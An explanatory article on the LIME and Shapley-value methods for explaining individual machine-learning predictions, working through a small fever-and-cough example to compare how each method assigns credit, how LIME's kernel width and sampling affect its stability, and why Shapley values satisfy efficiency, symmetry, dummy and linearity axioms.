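# LIME and Shapley values: what they measure about a model's predictions, what they cost to compute, and whether they can be averaged

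## What question do LIME and Shapley values try to answer?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Shapley values are two ways to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each gives every part of the input a number, which is positive if that part raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the flu and decide whether to accept the prediction. Most users encounter Shapley values through SHAP, a framework and software library from 2017.

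### Models and their predictions

A model here is a function that takes d features and returns a number, such as a price, a risk score or the probability of a class like "flu". A feature is any part of the input that is to receive a score, such as a column in a table of patients, a word in a document or a patch of an image. When a model chooses among several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately and treat its probability as the output. A prediction is the output for one particular input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down a reason for any of those outputs.

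Some models need no separate explanation, because you can read each feature's contribution off the formula. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) gives the example f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where both features range evenly between −1 and 1 and so average zero. If x₁ is 1/2 and x₂ is 1/3, then x₁ adds 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the model's average output and x₂ subtracts 3 × 1/3 = 1. The two cancel, so the prediction is 4, the same as the average. A model is called additive when, as here, each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the other features.

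Most models that people want explained are not additive. Their features interact, so the effect of several features together is not the sum of their separate effects, and no fixed coefficient can measure what one feature is worth. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that this is not true of deep neural networks or of ensembles, which combine many smaller models such as decision trees. These models are so large that reading every parameter would not help a person understand them. Even an additive model can be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, a reader will not grasp why the model made it, even though they can inspect each weight.

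A model can score well on test data for reasons unrelated to its task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. The explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that the test posts shared, so there was no reason to expect it to do as well on text from elsewhere.

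### What the scores are about

Feature importance is a general term for a score of how much a feature matters to a model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" They reserve the term attribution for splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature, which is what LIME and SHAP do. They distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they treat as a property of the model itself: how far a person can predict, check or modify its behaviour from its structure alone.

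They also distinguish it from cause and effect. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis because of a flaw in how the data was assembled. A model trained on that data may well use the ID number, and a good explanation of its predictions would then correctly give the ID number a high score, even though ID numbers don't cause illness. The score describes how the model makes its predictions, which may differ from how the illness works. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing the two as a major source of misreading when the stakes are high.

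A local explanation consists of the scores for one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the *Titanic*. A simple probabilistic model starts from the overall survival rate of 32% and gives her a 67% chance of survival. Only being female raises her predicted chance; travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly. For a man, sex would have lowered the prediction. "Sex matters a great deal to this model" is therefore a reasonable global statement, but it doesn't show whether sex raised or lowered the prediction for a particular passenger. Ribeiro and colleagues go further and say that a feature can be important globally and unimportant for a given prediction,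 or the reverse. Practitioners nevertheless often average many local explanations to get a global ranking.

LIME and the general form of SHAP are model-agnostic, meaning that they work on a model of any type. They can do this because they treat the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording what comes out. The attraction, for Štrumbelj and Kononenko, is partly convenience. A hospital or bank that replaces its model with a better one of a different kind can keep the same explanation method, and an analyst can compare how two unlike models treat the same case. The price is that a model-agnostic method cannot exploit anything it might have learned from the model's internals. (SHAP also comes in faster versions for particular types of model, which do use them.)

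For a method that can only run the model and observe its outputs, the natural unit of computation is the model evaluation, one run of the model on one input. For a neural network, this is one forward pass, which computes the output from the input. The time an explanation takes depends on how many evaluations it needs and how slow each one is. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees (1,000 in their case), using 5,000 altered copies of the input. For Inception, an image-recognition network from Google, they report about ten minutes per prediction. Hardware has improved since, but models have also come to need more computation.

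### Removing features and running the model again

Both methods make copies of the input in which some features are missing, run the model on each copy, and assign credit to features according to how the output changes. For a document, "missing" can mean that a word is deleted; for an image, LIME greys out a patch. The choice is less obvious for a table, because most models can't handle a blank where a patient's age should be, so some other value has to stand in. The methods differ in which copies they make and how they turn the outputs into scores. LIME fits a simple formula to the outputs, and the Shapley value is an average of the changes.

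A very small model is enough to show why the choice of copies matters. Lundberg and Lee used one in a study of how people assign credit. Its two features are fever and cough, each either present or absent, and its output is a sickness score:

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| present | absent | 5 |
| absent | present | 5 |
| present | present | 2 |

The rule is medically odd, but these four numbers describe the model completely. A patient with both symptoms has a score of 2. How much did each symptom contribute to that score?

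This patient scores 2 and a patient with no symptoms scores 0, so the fever and cough together raise the score by 2 points. The obvious way to measure each symptom's contribution is to remove it and see how the score changes. Without the fever, the patient would have only a cough and score 5, so by this measure the fever contributed 2 − 5 = −3. By the same reasoning, the cough also contributed −3. These contributions add up to −6, but the actual change is +2.

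Both subtractions are correct, but they use only three of the four rows. They leave out the score for a patient with no symptoms, so if that score were 100 instead of 0, the answer would still be −3 for each symptom. Starting from the patient with no symptoms and adding each symptom on its own also uses only three rows. It gives +5 for fever and +5 for cough, a total of 10, but leaves out the row for the patient in question.

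The interaction between the symptoms causes the problem. If their separate effects simply added up, a patient with both would score 10. The actual score is 2, and the difference of −8 comes from the combination of symptoms. Removing one symptom at a time from the full set counts the whole −8 twice, once for fever and once for cough, while adding one at a time to the empty set leaves it out.

Adding the symptoms one at a time gives credits that sum to the right total. If we add the fever first, the score rises from 0 to 5, then falls to 2 when we add the cough. Fever gets +5 and cough gets −3, which sum to 2. If we add the cough first, the credits swap, so cough gets +5 and fever gets −3. Nothing in the model favours either order, so a rule for sharing credit needs a way to handle the order. The Shapley value averages each symptom's credit over all possible orders.

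Removing one input at a time can also miss a contribution altogether. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Hiding either input leaves the result certain to be 1, so both inputs get a score of zero. But if both are hidden, and all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the expected result is only 3/4. Knowing both inputs raises it by 1/4, and the procedure attributes none of that increase to either one. The same thing can happen in ordinary data whenever two columns carry much the same information, since either column can still supply it when the other is hidden. This mattered in practice because, according to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, the two general explanation methods that existed before theirs, both from 2008, perturbed one feature at a time.

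Their solution was to evaluate every subset of the features. The sickness score needs only four evaluations, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so ten features have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million. This makes evaluating every subset impractical for any model with a realistic number of inputs, and much of the later research on these methods has looked for ways to approximate the full result with fewer evaluations.

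### From game theory to machine learning

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games in which players cooperate and earn a joint payoff. The problem is to work out how much each player's part is worth, given what every possible group of players, or coalition, could have earned by itself. Shapley set a few conditions for a reasonable answer, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity, and showed that only one rule meets them all. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". It became a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*. When the rule is applied to predictions, the features are the players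 and the model's output is the payoff. The table of sickness scores is then a game of two players, with one row for each coalition.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko took this step for individual predictions. Their earlier method retrained the classifier on every subset of features. In 2010 they removed the need for retraining, proved that the contributions they computed were Shapley values, and estimated them from a sample of the subsets. Their 2013 paper, published in a 2014 journal volume, covered both classification and regression models and included an experiment with 122 students, who seemed to understand a model better when they saw such explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 without using game theory. They trained a simple model to approximate the complicated one near a single input. Also in 2016, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*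 expressed Shapley values in LIME's formalism. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and they named their own version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

SHAP has since spread well beyond machine learning. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, searched the research database Scopus for papers that use explanations of a model to form scientific hypotheses. Of the 56 papers they confirmed by hand to use explainable AI, 39 used SHAP. Their search terms included the word "SHAP", which must have tilted the sample somewhat toward it. But SHAP was even more common in a review of health research, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, where 21 of the 22 studies that applied an explanation method used SHAP and one used LIME.

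## What does LIME measure?

LIME's score for a feature estimates how much the model's output changes when that feature is present rather than absent, for inputs similar to the one being explained. The scores are the coefficients of a surrogate model, a simple formula that LIME fits to the model's outputs. This formula is usually linear, so it adds a constant to the coefficients of the features that are present.

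### The algorithm step by step

LIME begins by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise and that can each be on or off. For a document, the parts are words, even if the model works on unreadable numerical codes. For an image, they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME represents the original input as a list of d ones, one for each part, and a copy with some parts missing has zeros in their places. This choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The colour is everywhere, so no list of important patches can explain the label.

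Table columns have no natural "off" state, so LIME's default implementation splits each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. A feature is on if its value falls in the same bin as the value in the original row. A coefficient for age is therefore a coefficient for a statement like "age is between 40 and 52". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes this implementation in detail.

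LIME then makes N altered copies. For a document, it randomly picks how many words to keep, and then which ones. For a table, it picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin. It treats each column separately, so the copies lose any correlation between columns, even a strong one.

LIME runs the model once on each copy and records the output. It also gives each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a setting called the kernel width. The weight is 1 for the original, about 0.37 for a copy at distance σ, and about 0.02 for one at distance 2σ. Ribeiro and colleagues use straight-line distance for images and cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between the copy's list of ones and zeros and the original's.

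Finally, LIME selects K features and fits the formula. It selects them with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes. A heavy enough penalty makes every coefficient zero. As the penalty is relaxed, features enter the formula one after another, and LIME keeps K of them. It then discards Lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has made too small, and fits new ones by weighted least squares: it chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors. (In practice the software uses ridge regression for this last step, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. That penalty is usually negligible, but not always.)

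Ribeiro and colleagues summarise the procedure in one objective:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x is the input, and G is the set of permitted surrogates g. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the copies. Each copy appears in two forms, as an input z that the model can process and as a list z′ of ones and zeros. Its weight is πₓ(z). The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME uses Lasso as an approximation.

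### Fitting the sickness score

We can apply LIME by hand to the sickness-score model from the previous section. The patient has both a fever and a cough and scores 2. Two symptoms allow only four copies, so we don't need to sample, and we can keep both features. Suppose that each missing symptom halves a copy's weight, as happens with the kernel if D² is the number of missing symptoms and σ is about 1.2.

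| Copy | Model's score | Weight | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever and cough | 2 | 1 | 2.89 |
| fever only | 5 | 0.5 | 3.22 |
| cough only | 5 | 0.5 | 3.22 |
| neither | 0 | 0.25 | 3.56 |

The best-fitting formula has a constant of 32/9, or about 3.56, and a coefficient of −1/3 for each symptom. There is a simple way to check the coefficients. The two copies with a fever have a weighted average score of (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 5)/1.5 = 3. The two without a fever average (0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 0)/0.75 = 3⅓. The difference is −1/3, and the calculation for cough is the same. (This shortcut gives the least-squares answer because each missing symptom multiplies the weight by the same factor, whatever the other symptom is.)

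The coefficients are negative because, near this patient, removing one symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. The copy with neither symptom makes them less negative, but it has the smallest weight.

The formula gives this patient a score of 2.89, although the model's prediction is 2. The two coefficients also don't add up to the 2 points by which the patient's score exceeds that of someone with no symptoms. LIME doesn't require either, because it fits the formula to keep the total error over all the copies small. A linear formula can't represent the interaction between fever and cough, and this one accounts for only 1/65 of the weighted variation in the scores, an R² of about 0.015. A user who saw only the coefficients wouldn't know this. Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest showing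 users an estimate of how well the surrogate fits.

For the same model and prediction, the signs of the coefficients also depend on the weights, which define what counts as nearby. If each missing symptom multiplies the weight by 0.6 instead of 0.5, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.4, both coefficients are zero. If all four copies have equal weight, both are +1. With a very narrow kernel, both approach −3, the result of removing one symptom at a time.

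### Does LIME find the features a model uses?

It is hard to check LIME's explanations of a large neural network, because nobody knows the right ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models that people can read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most 10 words for any one review, which served as the correct explanation. LIME made 15,000 altered copies of each test review and listed 10 words. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words the model used, for both types of model and both sets of reviews.

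"Why Should I Trust You?" also tests a greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. This method does substantially worse on decision trees, where removing one word at a time often has no effect, as in the "1 OR 1" example. LIME avoids this problem by altering many words at once.

This is good evidence that the sampling and selection work when a few words determine the prediction, but much weaker evidence that they work for the models people most want to explain, which may use thousands of features in combination. The test also checked only whether an explanation included the right words, so an explanation could pass even if its coefficients had the wrong signs or sizes.

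### What the coefficients converge to

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the coefficients that LIME gives for a linear model, using a simplified version of LIME's procedure for tables. Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the analysis to the default procedure and to any model whose outputs stay within fixed limits, but leaves out the ridge penalty and feature selection. It proves that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, and gives a formula for those values.

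With a wide kernel, a column's coefficient is the model's average output over copies in which the column stays in its original bin, minus the average over copies in which it moves to another. This is the same difference of averages as in the sickness example. The general formula implies that a column the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. It also implies that when the model is linear, each column's LIME coefficient is proportional to its coefficient in the model.

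The constant of proportionality can be zero, however. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the model's output rises by 2 for each unit, and the row has the value 1. With four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so the coefficient is 2 × 3.33, or about 6.7. With five bins, the value falls in the bin from −2 to 2, which averages 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the coefficient is 0, however strongly the model depends on the column. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of bins from four to five for a linear model of ten columns, all ten LIME coefficients dropped to nearly zero.

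When LIME bins a table's features, two rows that share all their bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. The surrogate can't match both predictions, so at least one row must have a mismatch like the one in the sickness example. But two nearly identical rows on either side of a bin's edge can get very different explanations.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proved a similar convergence result for images. It also found that LIME's score for a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over the pixels in that patch. Integrated gradients is an explanation method that uses the model's rate of change with respect to each pixel.

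### How kernel width changes the answer

The kernel width determines what "local" means in LIME, and there is no agreed way to choose it. For tables, the default grows with the square root of the number of columns, d. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75 × √d, and Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d), which is slightly larger. Under Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, a copy that shares no bins with the original row still has a weight of about 0.51, roughly half that of a copy that shares every bin, regardless of the number of columns. At such widths, the explanation is local mainly because it refers to the row's own bins.

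A narrower kernel makes the explanation more local, but narrowing it can distort the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a non-linear model on wine data and explained one prediction at many widths. One coefficient changed sign, so a user could conclude that the feature raised the prediction or lowered it, depending on the width. Their earlier paper explains a model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂, which depends equally strongly on both columns. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and at 0.53 the second coefficient disappeared. This example used a version of LIME that measures distance from the actual values in the row. In the default version, which only checks whether bins match, the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model.

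Garreau and von Luxburg also report that all coefficients shrink to zero as the kernel narrows. The ridge penalty is probably responsible. Their formula for linear models, which assumes no penalty, doesn't contain the kernel width, and the coefficients in the sickness example approach −3 rather than 0. With a penalty, if nearly every copy has a negligible weight, errors on those copies add almost nothing to the loss, so keeping the coefficients close to zero minimizes the total.

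*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports the same problem in explanations of images, for which it gives a default width of 0.25. The analysis assumes that LIME switches each patch on or off with equal probability and that D² is the number of missing patches. With 20 patches, a copy that lacks half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A copy that lacks only one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about 2 in 100,000 copies have at most one patch missing. With weights this small, the penalty dominates the fit. In the paper's experiments on 100 photographs, the surrogate's R² at this width was close to zero. But these figures depend heavily on the choice of distance. With the cosine distance, a copy that lacks half its patches would have a weight of about 0.25 at the same width.

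Sarpong and Commey note that each kernel defines a different attribution. One kernel, used without a penalty, produces Shapley values, but LIME's own kernel doesn't satisfy the conditions that define Shapley values.

### Why two runs can disagree

LIME draws new copies each time it runs, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that tables add another source of randomness, because LIME chooses a bin and then also draws a new value within it. Feature selection can then magnify small differences. If two features are almost tied for the last place in the list, which one the user sees depends on sampling noise.

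Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. But Tan and colleagues found that, for narrow kernels, LIME was more stable when they removed the weights. Low weights reduce the influence of distant copies, but they also reduce the effective sample size.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured the disagreement on medical data. They trained a random forest to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements and explained one prediction 100 times. Each run used 1,000 copies and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every explanation. A second model, a recurrent neural network, predicted sepsis from 25 variables recorded over 24 hours, giving LIME 600 features to choose from. For this model they compared runs by the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number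 that appear in either. The index ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 for the two patients they examined, so two explanations of the same prediction typically shared only one or two of their five features.

The sepsis model is a hard case, with 600 features and only 1,000 copies, but more copies don't always solve the problem. In the experiments on photographs, Tan and colleagues compared the 20 highest-scoring patches across ten runs. At the width of 0.25, the Jaccard index was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 patches. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that for film reviews from IMDB, small changes in the number of copies produced very different explanations when that number was below about 4,000. Earlier studies had often used 500 copies.

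LIME's settings can matter as much as the sample size. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, using data from several Italian financial institutions. They proposed two measures of stability: the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, and how often the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs. Over ten runs on the same applicant, both measures were high with well-chosen settings, but a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty produced a different explanation each time. A single run can't reveal this instability, but anyone who uses LIME can check for it by repeating the run and computing the two measures. The ten runs in the study took about ten seconds on a laptop.

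### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to make more copies, but *BayLIME* (2020) points out that this may be impractical when the model is slow or users need a quick answer. The number of copies needed is also hard to know in advance. S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, determines it during the run. Lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with whatever the formula doesn't yet account for. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the same feature would probably be chosen in a new sample. If not, it makes more copies and starts again.

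On the sepsis model, this raised the Jaccard index to between 0.78 and 1, with a limit of 100,000 copies instead of LIME's 1,000. Sampling noise falls only with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the gap between two candidate features quadruples the number of copies needed to tell them apart. If the features are exactly tied, no number is enough, so the method needs a limit.

Other remedies change how LIME obtains or uses the copies. DLIME, a 2019 variant, uses nearby rows of the training data instead of random samples. It gives the same answer every time, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the answer may be poor where there are few training rows. The OptiLIME method searches for a kernel width that balances stability against how closely the surrogate fits. BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which can combine evidence from the copies with prior estimates of the coefficients.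 The result then depends less on the particular sample but more on the priors.

Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling. One version of their method, GLIME, mostly makes copies close to the original and counts them equally, whereas LIME makes many distant copies and gives them almost no weight. They proved that GLIME converges to the same explanation as LIME with far fewer copies, and in their tests 200 to 400 were enough for stable results. At a width of 0.25, however, their formula removes each patch with a probability of only about one in nine million, so nearly every copy would be the untouched photograph. Agreement between runs at that width is therefore little evidence that the explanation is informative. A second version adds random noise to the image instead of removing patches. It was also stable, but it measures how the output responds to slight changes rather than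 to the absence of a part.

Stability is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that, even by their own measures, repeated runs can agree with each other and still describe the model badly. A more flexible surrogate can improve the fit, but users no longer get one coefficient per feature. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports lower and less variable errors than LIME on two small datasets, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear formula with a kind of decision tree.

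*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 such variants and classifies them by the problems they address. Twenty target stability, 23 target fidelity (how well the surrogate imitates the model), and only three target the time an explanation takes. The review doesn't identify a best variant, and the evidence wouldn't support choosing one, because code was available for only about half of the methods and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. Papers that compared theirs with another variant often chose S-LIME or BayLIME, because both had published code.

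## What does a Shapley value measure?

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the model's output over every order in which the features could be added. The values for one prediction always add up to the difference between that prediction and the output with no features known, whereas LIME's coefficients generally don't. Shapley values involve no kernel width, but they depend on the value function v, which gives each coalition S of features a number v(S), here the model's output when only the features in S are known. Different ways of filling in the missing features lead to different Shapley values.

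### Two forms of the formula

When feature i joins a coalition S, the output changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Game theorists call this change the feature's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average marginal contribution over all d! orderings of the features:

φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over the orderings, and P is the set of features that come before i in each one. For the patient with a fever and a cough, fever contributes +5 in one ordering and −3 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of +5 and −3, which is +1. Cough's value is also +1, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2.

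With more features, many orderings repeat the same calculation, because a marginal contribution depends on which features came earlier but not on their order. Grouping the repeats gives a weighted sum over the coalitions S that don't contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The weight is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange those features and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions, and 1/3 for the pair.

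Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that these weights make every coalition size count equally. Feature i is equally likely to take any position in a random ordering, so each size has a total weight of 1/d, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of four other features has a weight of 1/1,260. A feature's effect when nothing else is known therefore matters far more than its effect in any one medium-sized coalition.

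### What the axioms require

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets Shapley's conditions, or axioms, which textbooks divide up in different ways. A common list has four:

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to v(all features) − v(no features). An explanation must account for the whole difference, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry:** if two features make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same value. The order of the columns in a table can't matter.
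- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is known, gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. The values for a random forest that averages 1,000 trees are thus the averages of the values for the individual trees.

If any one of these axioms is dropped, other rules satisfy the rest. Removing one feature at a time from the full set violates only efficiency, as in the example where fever and cough each scored −3. Adding the features in one fixed order violates only symmetry, and sharing the total equally among all features violates only the dummy axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule that gives dummy features zero and splits the total equally among the rest. This rule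 violates only linearity.

The proof that all four axioms together leave a single rule is short. We can break any value function into pieces, one for each coalition T, where a piece adds a fixed amount a(T) to the output once every feature in T is present. For the sickness score, the pieces are +5 for fever, +5 for cough and −8 for the two together. Within one piece, the features outside T are dummies and get zero. The features in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is a(T)/|T|. Linearity then lets us add up the pieces:

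φᵢ = Σ a(T)/|T|, over all coalitions T that contain i

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit this formula to a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi. For fever it gives 5 − 8/2 = 1, the same answer as before. The Shapley value can therefore be read as the feature's separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

### SHAP's version of the theorem

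Lundberg and Lee restated the result with three properties. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness requires a value of zero for any feature absent from the original input, such as a measurement that nobody took. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that all of a feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same, the feature's value does not fall. The theorem draws on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, who proved without assuming linearity that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition equivalent to consistency. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any explanation of the same additive form that doesn't use Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

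They left symmetry off their list because they believed consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows that it doesn't. Its counterexample assigns credit by adding features in a single fixed order. For the sickness score, such a rule might always add cough first, giving cough +5 and fever −3. This satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but it treats two symptoms with identical roles differently. The theorem holds if symmetry is added and both symmetry and consistency are restricted to features present in the input. SHAP values satisfy symmetry anyway, so the mistake affects only the argument for them.

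Symmetry is not always desirable, however. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by Frye and others to relax it when one feature is known to cause another. Their "asymmetric" Shapley values average only over orderings that are consistent with what is known, such as those that place causes before their effects. A cause can then receive the credit for a feature that follows from it.

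### Why LIME's fit had the opposite sign

In the LIME example, both symptoms had a coefficient of −1/3, yet their Shapley values are +1. Both methods average the same two effects of fever, −3 with a cough and +5 without one. The Shapley value weights them equally. The LIME fit gave −3 a weight of two thirds and +5 a weight of one third, because copies with the cough are more similar to the patient, so its average is −2 + 5/3 = −1/3.

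The signs differ because LIME's coefficients mainly reflect what happens when this patient loses one symptom, while the Shapley values divide up the 2-point difference between her score and that of someone with no symptoms. A user who read either number as a measure of the other quantity would get the direction wrong.

This can happen with less artificial models too. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* compares the two methods on two decision trees. On a tree that used all ten of its features, the methods estimated opposite directions for some effects. On a tree that used only three of 100 features, their estimates of the effects' sizes differed noticeably.

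### Shapley values as a regression

LIME and Shapley values are more closely related than their formulas suggest. If we fit LIME's linear formula to every coalition, with no penalty and no feature selection, a particular set of weights makes the coefficients exactly equal to the Shapley values. For a coalition of s features, the weight is

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. This is the Shapley kernel. It is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, and Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain that the infinite weights act as constraints. The formula's constant must equal v(no features), and the coefficients must sum to v(all features) − v(no features).

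For the sickness score, this forces the formula to be right at both ends, and the best it can then do in between is to give each symptom +1:

| Symptoms present | Model's score | LIME's fit | Fit with Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever and cough | 2 | 2.89 | 2 |
| fever only | 5 | 3.22 | 1 |
| cough only | 5 | 3.22 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 3.56 | 0 |

The Shapley fit exactly matches the prediction being explained but is off by 4 points for a patient with only one symptom. So local accuracy isn't evidence that the explanation imitates the model well on other inputs.

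Comparing the coefficients βᵢ and βⱼ of any two features shows why the kernel works in general. At the best fit, moving a small amount from βⱼ to βᵢ can't reduce the error, so the weighted errors over coalitions containing i have the same sum as those over coalitions containing j. Coalitions with both features appear in both sums and cancel. The rest form pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither feature. The fitted outputs of each pair differ by βᵢ − βⱼ, so βᵢ − βⱼ must be a weighted average of the differences v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}).

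The weights in that average come from the kernel. For each s, there are C(d − 2, s − 1) pairs whose coalitions have s features, and multiplying this number by the kernel weight always gives 1/d, so every size counts equally. Subtracting the formula for φⱼ from the formula for φᵢ leaves the same differences v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}), each with the weight |T|! · (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!, and again every size has the same total weight. So φᵢ − φⱼ equals βᵢ − βⱼ for every pair of features. Since the coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same sum, they are identical.

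Charnes and others published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge it in a footnote, saying they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper. Van Batenburg considers Lundberg and Lee's proof incomplete and supplies a full one.

Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel doesn't give more weight to copies close to the original than to distant ones. With ten features, coalitions of one feature and coalitions of nine each have a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Covert and Lee note that other kernels also lead to known quantities. Equal kernel weights, for example, give the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contributions with equal weight on every coalition, rather than on every coalition size as the Shapley value does. The two values are the same when there are only two features, which is why LIME with equal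 weights also gave +1 for each symptom.

The theorem makes it possible to estimate all d values at once from one sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's estimator, KernelSHAP, uses the theorem this way.

### Do people share credit this way?

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. They asked 30 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. Another 52 recruits read a story about three men who answered five, four and no questions correctly. The men were jointly paid $1 for each correct answer of the best man, or $5 in total. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split the $4 that either could have earned alone, and the first man gets the last dollar, which only he could have earned. The participants' most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method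 that passes contributions backwards through a neural network.

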